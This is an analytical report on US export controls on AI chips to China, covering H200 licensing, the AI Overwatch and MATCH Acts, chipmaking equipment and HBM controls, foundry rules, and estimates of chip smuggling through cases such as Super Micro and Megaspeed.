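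In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule putting this into effect. A chip can get case-by-case review for China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A chip that exceeds either limit stays under a presumption of denial. Nvidia's proposed B30A, half as powerful as a B300, would have a TPP of about 27,000, so it would fail despite its memory bandwidth of only about 4,000 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is about 80 points below the TPP limit, and BIS cited it and the H200 as examples, so the agency probably chose the limits to fit existing products.

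BIS also attached conditions:

- The applicant's total exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP from the day the product went on sale.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no better than the application claims.
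- The buyer may not be a military user or give one remote access. If it rents the chips out, it may not pass models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

The cap makes it much harder to repeat the H20 strategy through this route. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its cap, which is half of those sales, is zero. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

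The conditions on buyers are weaker because BIS has to rely largely on what the Chinese customer tells the exporter about its security and users.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. The chips therefore have to go through the United States, where they undergo the test and the government collects a 25% tariff when they arrive. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which may be why it replaced the 15% share. Oddly, a Chinese company can apply for H200s with some hope of success if it wants them for a data centre in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial if the data centre is in Malaysia.

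### What the licences led to

Companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also lists 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Being on that list does not by itself make a company a military end user under the export rules.

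The "case by case" review may have been less careful than it sounds. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

Chips approved for export have not necessarily been shipped. The committee's records carry the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In mid-July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

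By then the main obstacle was Beijing. Chinese officials told companies that month that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should use Chinese processors first for running models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

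In early November AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

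These figures don't fit together well. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, $2.4 billion pays for 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. If almost none had arrived by mid-July, as Kessler said, most of the stockpile should appear in that quarter's sales. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold, or the two people who gave Reuters the number may have been wrong. The number of chips running on the mainland is easier to estimate and is probably in the tens of thousands, a small fraction of what BIS approved.

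### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS wrote the January policy without asking for public comment and could change it the same way. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would put part of the policy into statute. It would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block each new licence for other advanced chips, including the H200.

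The Senate's version of the annual defence bill had included the Act since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the leaders of both chambers needed to put it in the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks then confronted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, at a hearing. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it. By 8 December the text was in the House's defence bill but not yet law, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

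### Should the United States sell chips a generation behind?

Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia chips write software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang made the commercial case in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

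Opponents answer that China is short of compute and that every H200 adds to its supply. Calling the H200 "a generation behind" also understates what it can do. Several companies each received 10,000 H200s, a batch with the arithmetic speed of about 67,000 H20s.

Much of this disagreement is about whether Nvidia chips replace Chinese ones or add to the supply. If Huawei can't sell all the chips it makes, each H200 takes a sale from it, and the dependence argument has some force. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, each H200 adds to the number of chips China has.

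Prices suggest a shortage. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. Beijing's import limits must account for some of that rise, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if they could get enough good Chinese chips. The sales therefore seem to add to the supply of Chinese chips more than they replace it.

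Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. But Beijing has the final say. It allowed in H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and kept most of the work of running models for Chinese suppliers. Lutnick's plan required the buyer's government to cooperate, or at least not to notice, but Beijing seems to take the risk of dependence seriously and to have found a way to get much of the benefit of Nvidia's chips without it.

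The $2.4 billion in revenue would have been about 4% of Nvidia's $57 billion in total sales in the same quarter of 2025, and the share must have been lower in 2026 if the company kept growing. Such a small share gives little support to the claim that chip sales to China pay for American research.

The sales also added little to Chinese compute, but only because Beijing limited the imports. Had all 879,868 approved chips arrived, they would have matched at least 880,000 H100s in arithmetic performance. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, equal to some 460,000 H100s. Full delivery would have brought in about $22 billion, which supporters could have cited as a substantial benefit, but it would also have given China nearly twice the compute of Huawei's planned 910C output. On this evidence, the opponents have the better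 argument, because the benefits supporters expected depended on choices Beijing declined to make, while China gets the compute as soon as Beijing lets the chips in.

The graphics cards may matter more than the H200s. If the RTX Pro 5500 needs no licence, its TPP must be below 4,800. Three million cards just under that limit would have the combined arithmetic speed of about 900,000 H200s, though the true figure is probably lower. Graphics cards also usually have slower memory and links, which makes them much less useful for training large models. Still, that order could roughly match the raw arithmetic speed of everything BIS approved in six months of licensing, and neither the 50% cap nor the laboratory test applies to a chip that needs no licence.

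## Should controls reach the memory and machines used to make AI chips?

Licences for finished accelerators limit only what China imports. Chinese companies can also make chips at home, or design a chip and have a foreign factory build it. The United States tries to limit both by restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking machines and the orders that foreign factories may accept.

### From design to finished accelerator

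Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, then builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. An advanced processor needs dozens of layers. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately, by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and its memory side by side.

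| Stage | Leading suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Deposition and etching | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Inspection | KLA | United States |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
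| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

American companies are strong in most types of chipmaking machines but don't make advanced lithography equipment, so the United States depends on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of it.

### Why older machines can still make advanced chips

Lithography limits how finely a factory can print a circuit. The usual formula is:

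Smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can use. The factor k depends on the process but can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

Immersion machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the aperture to 1.35, so the limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the standard aperture of 0.33, their limit is about 10 nanometres, though factories get about 13 in practice. EUV light is very hard to work with because air and glass both absorb it. ASML's machines make it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, then steer it through a vacuum with mirrors.

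The finest wires in a "7-nanometre" chip (the name isn't a measurement) have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure. A factory using an immersion machine has to use multiple patterning, which means printing half of the lines first and the other half in the gaps, or using deposition and etching to turn each printed line into two or four. This takes more machine time and gives more chances for error. If a process needed 30 extra steps and each one spoiled 1% of the chips, only 74% would survive.

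TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines in 2018, which showed that the method worked. SMIC, China's largest foundry, used the same method, and in 2023 the research firm TechInsights found one of its 7-nanometre chips in a Huawei phone. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. That share would be poor for a commercial foundry, but a government that wants the chips can subsidise the cost of the defective ones.

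### Which machines China can't buy

- *The Netherlands* has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed a licence to export its better immersion machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i.
- *Japan* has required licences since July 2023 for 23 kinds of equipment, including tools for lithography, etching and deposition.
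- *The United States* began restricting tools for advanced chips in October 2022. It also stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips without a licence. BIS revised the list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and extended it again in December 2024.

These controls still allow a lot of trade, because many of the same tools also make older chips. The House Select Committee on China reported in October 2025 that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Much of that spending was legal, and some was probably stockpiling ahead of new rules.

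The machines already in China are a serious problem for this strategy, because Huawei needs few of them to make its AI chips. Each Ascend 910C contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 80 of these processors, so a 40% yield gives 32 working ones, enough for 16 chips. Bloomberg reported a plan to make 600,000 910Cs, which would take 37,500 wafers. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, that is 1.5 million exposures a year. One modern machine that handles 250 wafers an hour could do this by running 70% of the time.

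A real factory would need several machines because it dedicates them to particular layers, and SMIC also needs machines to make phone chips. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, China already owns enough immersion machines, so a ban on new ones would mostly limit later expansion.

### High-bandwidth memory

BIS restricted HBM in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The measure is memory bandwidth density:

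Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in square millimetres

Memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China. An HBM3 stack, the type used on an H100, moves 819 gigabytes a second from about 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 per square millimetre. A typical graphics-memory chip manages about 0.4, so the threshold separates the two products. The control also covers stacks made in Samsung and SK Hynix factories in South Korea, through the foreign direct product rule.

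Chinese companies had time to stockpile memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that they had about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung, which was enough for 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's share to run out by the end of the year, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory.

CXMT had about 4% of the world memory market in the second quarter of 2025, according to its share prospectus. Late that year, the press reported that CXMT was sending HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026.

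Two million stacks are enough for 250,000 910Cs, but Huawei reportedly plans to make 600,000, which would take 4.8 million stacks. Bloomberg also reported that the whole Ascend line could have up to 1.6 million processor dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. On these forecasts, memory would limit output to less than a third of what the supply of processor dies would allow.

The estimates are over a year old, and people who study Huawei disagree even about its past production. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Bloomberg's figures imply about 300,000 for the 910C alone. Huawei has also announced its own brand of HBM, without naming the manufacturer. The first version, planned for early 2026, gives an accelerator 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, a third of the H200's, and a later one is meant to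 reach 4 terabytes a second. If Huawei can make the faster memory in volume, the shortage will ease much sooner than the CXMT forecast suggests. Still, memory looks like the tighter limit, and the few suppliers outside China can sell everything they make to other customers.

The HBM control has a large gap, however. It covers loose stacks but not memory already mounted beside a processor. Each H200 carries six stacks, so the 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 would have brought in roughly 5.3 million stacks. That is more than twice CXMT's forecast output for the year, and the memory is of a better generation.

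### Chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers

A company that can't get advanced chips from a domestic factory may try to order them from TSMC. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC processor inside a Huawei Ascend 910B, although Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Outside estimates of how many processors reached Huawei range from two to three million.

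To help foundries spot such orders, BIS had told them to investigate any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. In a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained that this wasn't enough because chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit, then have another company package several together. Contracts could prevent the foundry from studying the customer's design files, and it's hard to determine a chip's performance from those files anyway.

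BIS therefore turned the burden of proof around. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* summarises the rule, it presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry knows which process it uses, so it can apply this test without trusting the customer. The rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

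1. The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies such as Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, or has "authorized" status. The second option was open to designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries that let the foundry report their details to BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
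3. One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the count.

The transistor count applies to the whole package, so designers can't get under the limit by splitting a design across several chips. Two chips of 29 billion transistors each would pass separately, but a package containing both has 58 billion and is over the limit.

In November 2026 BIS closed the second and third routes to any designer that is in, or has its ultimate parent in, a country of concern (including China and Russia), Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (이, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a design company in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces from Korean or Taiwanese factories. Two US senators had asked for something similar in June, according to The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026).

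The effect on ordinary products may be large. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs a 12-nanometre television chip with 5 billion transistors. Until November, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and ship it without a licence. The count no longer exempts the chip, and the company can't join the approved list because BIS excludes anyone with headquarters in an arms-embargoed country. TSMC therefore needs a licence, even though no one would use the chip to train a language model. A Malaysian designer is somewhat better off because it can apply for the list.

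*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that TSMC would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers got US licences. That leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which Nvidia stopped using for its best chips in 2016. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) warned of disruption to phone, television and car chips.

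BIS could reduce this damage without letting AI chips through again. A licence exception for packages with, say, fewer than 10 billion transistors and no HBM would exempt most television chips. The exception would need a reliable company to do the packaging and report the transistor count, because someone could otherwise combine the chips later.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is a bill meant to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment up to the American level. Its text has changed several times. The March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), required US officials to ask allied governments for countrywide controls on certain equipment, or measures with the same practical effect. Officials also had to ask them to refuse licences for exports to particular Chinese factories and for servicing the machines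 there. Under an April version before the House (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), officials would identify the most important equipment and factories within 90 days, then update the findings every year for five years.

Negotiation is only part of the plan. In *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, the consultancy Capstone describes the bill as a major extension of US law to foreign companies. Washington can attempt this because ASML's EUV machines use light sources built in San Diego.

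The bill was introduced in the House on 2 April and approved in committee on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures. The negotiated defence bill released on 8 December included all three, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill the next day, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

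The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily Online, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise". The newspaper has an interest in the dispute, but Dutch reporting agrees on the substance. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister planned to go to Washington to lobby against the bill, and that the EU's trade commissioner said allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another.

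The sponsors answer, in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, that US restrictions are already stricter than those of allies. An American toolmaker may therefore lose a sale to a Dutch or Japanese one while the Chinese factory still gets its machine. This complaint is fair, but it supports a common rule more than an American one. Years of diplomacy under President Biden narrowed the gap without closing it, and the sponsors may think those efforts lacked the threat of unilateral action.

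Toolmakers could also lose a lot of money. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That estimate seems to be based on ASML losing nearly all of its Chinese business, which is about a fifth of its revenue. A loss that large is unlikely if the final controls focus on advanced factories. The AI boom has also given ASML plenty of other customers, though smaller suppliers may have fewer.

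Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who supports restricting advanced technology, thought the proposal too broad and wanted changes before a vote. A countrywide ban on a machine stops its use for car chips as well as AI chips. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the sponsors, replies that China uses front companies to get around restrictions on named companies. A lithography machine is too large to hide easily, but once it is inside China, foreign officials can't readily check what it is used to make. For immersion machines, at least, a countrywide ban seems easier to defend than a list of banned buyers.

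China was working on its own chipmaking machines long before this bill, though opponents of equipment controls often argue that controls push it to do so. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Tighter controls would give Chinese factories more reason to buy immature local tools, but would also take away the foreign machines they could use until the local ones are ready.

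ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that an administration can now change the controls at will, while a law would make them nearly permanent. The reversal on the H200 helps explain why Congress wants permanence. Allies who would have to give up sales also have more reason to join if they expect Washington to keep its commitments. But technical thresholds go out of date, so the yearly review in the April text is worth keeping.

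### Restricting chips or restricting machines

Controls on chips take effect as soon as shipments stop, but they must be enforced on every later shipment, and buyers can hide accelerators in ordinary cargo. Controls on chipmaking equipment cover far fewer items. ASML sells roughly 400 lithography machines a year worldwide, each the size of a vehicle or larger, and its engineers install them. But equipment controls work more slowly, because a new factory takes years to build and a machine delivered before the ban can run for decades.

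Controls on chipmaking machines affect fewer sales than controls on chips, but not necessarily less money. By the Select Committee's count, China provided 39% of the five big toolmakers' revenue in 2024, compared with a few per cent of Nvidia's in the autumn of 2026. The toolmakers' home governments are asked to give up more but get less of the credit if the policy works.

A ban on servicing would act faster than a ban on new machines. Capstone notes that the machines need frequent and complex maintenance, so without it, the ones China already has could deteriorate. Since a small number of existing machines can supply Huawei's AI chips, the servicing ban may be the most important part of the MATCH Act. But Chinese engineers have had years to learn the work and collect spare parts, and nobody outside the factories knows how long they could keep the machines running on their own.

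Controlling HBM has some of the advantages of controlling machines and some of controlling chips. Like the machines, HBM comes from few suppliers. Every new accelerator also uses more of it, so a control starts to limit production as soon as the stockpile runs out. The machines that etch the vertical wires and bond the stacks deserve more attention than they get, because they determine how fast CXMT can replace imported HBM. Flynn argued in 2020 that equipment controls should come before chip controls. That order is now hard to restore for processors because China has a stock of immersion machines, but China still has most of its catching up to do in HBM.

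## How do barred companies still get the use of controlled chips?

Chinese companies that can't get enough accelerators under licence or from domestic factories have three other ways to use controlled chips. They can buy chips smuggled into China, buy them through subsidiaries or shell companies abroad, or rent time remotely on chips in foreign data centres. The United States restricted these routes years apart, and it still allows one kind of sale.

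| Route | US licence needed since |
|---|---|
| Shipping controlled chips to China | October 2022 |
| Selling them to a Chinese-owned company in a third country | November 2023 |
| Supplying a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | November 2026 |
| Selling them to a Chinese-owned company inside the United States | No licence needed |

The last row follows from the definition of an export, because a sale between two Californian companies sends nothing abroad. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that American firms can therefore sell AI chips without a licence to Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Exporting those chips would still require a licence.

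### The smuggling cases

Most smuggling begins with diversion, the passing of a lawfully exported item to a user or country that may not have it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the cases that prosecutors and journalists have brought to light, and converts the chips into H100 equivalents by their 8-bit arithmetic speed. The largest cases, with three smaller American prosecutions, are:

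| Case | Chips | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees, United States | 80,000 | 141,000 | Charges in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | 50,000 | 111,000 | US investigation; company denies smuggling |
| Aperia, Singapore | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions, United States | 1,600 | 1,600 | Charges in August 2025 |
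| Janford Realtor, United States | 400 | 126 | Charges in November 2025 |

The three smaller American cases involve small trading companies. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a Florida firm, never dealt in property despite its name. The chip count for Hao Global, in Texas, is the most reliable in the table because it comes from a plea deal.

The Super Micro case is far bigger. Prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker, including a co-founder, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when it says $510 million worth reached China, but it alleges that most of the rest went there too. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) identifies the reported buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and notes that servers worth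 that much would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has a few hundred megawatts, so if the reports are right, somebody should have asked where a little-known company would find the capacity to run them.

Some evidence comes from inside China, where reselling controlled chips isn't a crime. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and South-East Asian trade data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutions. Grunewald also describes financing documents according to which Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China. According to the documents, the servers belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier was part of a company that sells liquor online. Moonshot disputes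 the documents.

### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so every total is extrapolated from known cases. The first careful estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers modelled small operations that bought from resellers and large ones that posed as cloud companies, then ran many simulations with different guesses about how many operations there were and how many chips each one bought.

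As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable. If the median estimate is right, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024. The estimated range for that share is 1% to 40%, so smuggling may be a minor problem for the policy or may have caused it to fail.

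Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026, covering the period through the end of 2025. It made two calculations:

- *From diversion.* Epoch AI added up the known cases, reduced the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for cases nobody has discovered. The median was 530,000 H100 equivalents.
- *From resale.* It multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells, and raised the result to allow for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was 700,000.

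Combining the two gave about 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS method for its resale calculation.

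The most important and least certain input is the share of smuggling that comes to light. The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Before any discount for false allegations, that implies a total of 350,000 if investigators and journalists have found 80% of the smuggling, and 2.8 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Tax evasion is a loose analogy for chip smuggling, so the resale calculation is a valuable check even though it uses some of the same news reports.

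Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the case total of 282,000, and no court has ruled on either. If every Megaspeed chip turned out to be in South-East Asia, the total would fall to about 170,000. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility, which is one reason its range is so wide.

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis claimed in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is about 1.2 million chips at the H100's power use, or about 2 million H100 equivalents if they were all in Nvidia's newer, more efficient racks. Both numbers are far above Epoch AI's median, although the SemiAnalysis figure also covers most of 2026.

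*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents some of the evidence. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts toward this trade only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, more than ordinary servers do.

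This is good evidence that expensive AI servers have been reaching China through South-East Asia, but weaker evidence for the full 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the Super Micro case's ratio of price to computing power, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100 equivalents, around half of the lowest reading of the claim. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis' private data.

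### Megaspeed

The three routes are hardest to tell apart in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It bought chips through a Singapore address and rented them to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it also let some of the chips go to China.

In November 2023, three weeks after BIS tightened its rules on sales to Chinese-owned companies, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, one of its executives, to a newly formed Singapore company. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. According to McGuire, drawing on New York Times reporting, Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars.

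By November 2025 Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. That is over three times the number of licensed H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China.

Suppliers needed a licence for every shipment of controlled chips to Megaspeed from 17 November 2023 if its ultimate parent was Chinese, but they needed none if it was really a Singaporean company. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba had lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said most of the directors were in China. This does not prove Chinese ownership in the legal sense, and investigators have not yet settled the question.

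The evidence of smuggling is thinner. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were in the warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The chips the audit didn't find may still be in Malaysia, but by Epoch AI's figures they were worth about $1.7 billion, and it would be strange for a rental company to leave that much hardware in storage.

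Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China. Nobody has said publicly how many of those chips, if any, were Megaspeed's. US officials also suspect her of spying for China.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. The same month, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its block list in June, but the company kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres.

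On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for 11 hours. He said in his prepared statement that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Gioino (2026), in *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*, reports that, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. That is compatible with the prepared statement, because the chips could have gone through other companies. The committee's Republican majority said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what it had earned from them, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling.

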